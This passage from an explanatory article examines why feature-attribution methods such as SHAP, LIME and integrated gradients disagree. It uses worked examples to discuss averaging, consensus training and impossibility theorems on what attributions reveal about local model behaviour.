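They instead use linearity alone to build attributions from simple functions that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose an attribution for one box, then add up boxes to approximate the model. With one such choice, for two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), this gives (1, 0.5), so x₂ gets credit although the model ignores it. Other choices of attribution for the box lead to other methods, so the user still has to choose one.

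Some proposed conditions conflict with the usual axioms. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressors, such as a watermark pixel that a model subtracts to recover an animal's fur. If that model is f = x₁ − x₂, the input is (5, 2) and the baseline is zero, the three axioms above force scores of (5, −2). Scoring the suppressor x₂ at zero therefore means giving up at least one of them. An engineer checking what the model uses would probably keep the axioms, but a scientist looking for features related to the class might not.

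### Averaging and training for agreement

Averaging works well when the results are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If the program covers every coalition, averaging five SHAP runs with 100 random background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 500 rows. This reduces the typical error by a factor of about 2.2 compared with a single 100-row run. Averaging over deliberately different baselines changes the comparison from one with a single input to one with a group.

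An average of attributions from different methods may not measure anything meaningful. In the earlier example of f = x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (1, −1) and integrated gradients are (1, 1). Their average is (1, 0), which suggests that x₂ doesn't matter, though both methods give it a nonzero attribution.

Averaging attributions over retrained models has a similar problem. *Signal or noise?* found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions from electrocardiogram-reading networks trained with different random seeds. It cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect more agreement, but networks that perform equally well don't necessarily compute the same function, so the axiom doesn't apply. An average over the networks may reveal patterns in the data, but a doctor who wants to know why the hospital's network raised an alarm needs an attribution for that network.

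Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train a network to predict well and, at the same time, to receive similar attributions from two methods:

Loss = (1 − λ) · prediction loss − λ · (μ · Spearman + (1 − μ) · Pearson)

The two correlations compare the attributions, λ sets the weight of agreement, and μ sets the balance between rankings and raw scores. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, which would reward disagreement, but its results show that agreement rose.)

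Researchers trained small networks on three tabular data sets to make the gradient and integrated gradients agree. On California housing data, rank agreement between the two rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training didn't use, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the networks still beat linear models.

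The name "integrated gradients" may hide a choice here too. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the method as the average gradient along a path, which fits the version without the input multiplier. That could explain why their integrated gradients already agreed well with the gradient before the special training, whereas Krishna and colleagues found that methods with the same two names consistently disagreed.

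Agreement can rise without the attributions becoming more accurate, because two methods can agree on a wrong ranking. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added uninformative random features. LIME put at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to under 1%. This is good evidence that consensus training didn't make the attributions meaningless, but it doesn't show whether they rank the useful features correctly.

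Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear, so the explanations may agree partly because the model is easier to explain. That can be worthwhile when building a new model, but it can't resolve a disagreement about a model already in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable, and that nobody has tested whether it helps people make better judgments.

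### Testing attributions on the task

A more direct approach is to decide what the user wants to know and check whether the attribution can be used to find it out. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) studies questions about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the output, or whether the output changes at all when a watermark changes.

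They treat such a question as a choice between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", which the user must make from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, they prove:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

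Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the guarantee is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that neighbourhood and another way outside it, as networks of ReLUs can. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

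Four one-feature models show why the theorem holds. With input x = 1 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output near x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| min(2x, 1) | Stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(x, 5 − 9x) | Rises | 5 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The first three models get the same attribution but behave differently near the input. The last behaves exactly like the first near the input but gets an attribution with the opposite sign.

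The theorem is about what a user can infer from a complete and linear method, and it applies even if the user runs only one method. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can meet a few intuitive conditions and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages for models of the form f = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and the average of xⁿ over the baseline data between ½ and 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models. This is true if the baseline data also average zero, but the stated conditions alone don't guarantee it. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline at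 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of models.

Their experiments are stronger evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction that raised the output and at identifying features with a large local effect. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but the tests used single pixels, so the result may not apply to whole objects.

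The theorem still leaves several uses open. Attributions can identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients also remain correct ways to divide the difference between the output and its baseline value among the features. In the first three rows of the table, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

For questions about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. Running the first three models at 0.9 and 1.1 gives outputs of (0.9, 1.1), (1.2, 0.8) and (1, 1), so the first rises, the second falls and the third stays flat. The score of 0.9 for debt in the invented report doesn't show that paying off some debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk, but the bank can check this by running the model with a lower debt.

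This approach has hidden choices too. The bank must decide how much to change the debt and whether the applicant's other features would change with it. Bilodeau and colleagues count a feature's effect as large if it makes the output vary more than 80% of other features do, and a different threshold would change which answers count as correct. The number of model runs also rises quickly when features interact. Testing 20 values of one feature takes 20 runs, but testing every combination of 20 values for three features takes 8,000.

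Interactions between features also limit what separate scores can express. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. Two separate scores can't predict all three results, because each would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. A single score of 1 for the pair predicts the effect of removing both features, but it doesn't show what happens when only one is removed.
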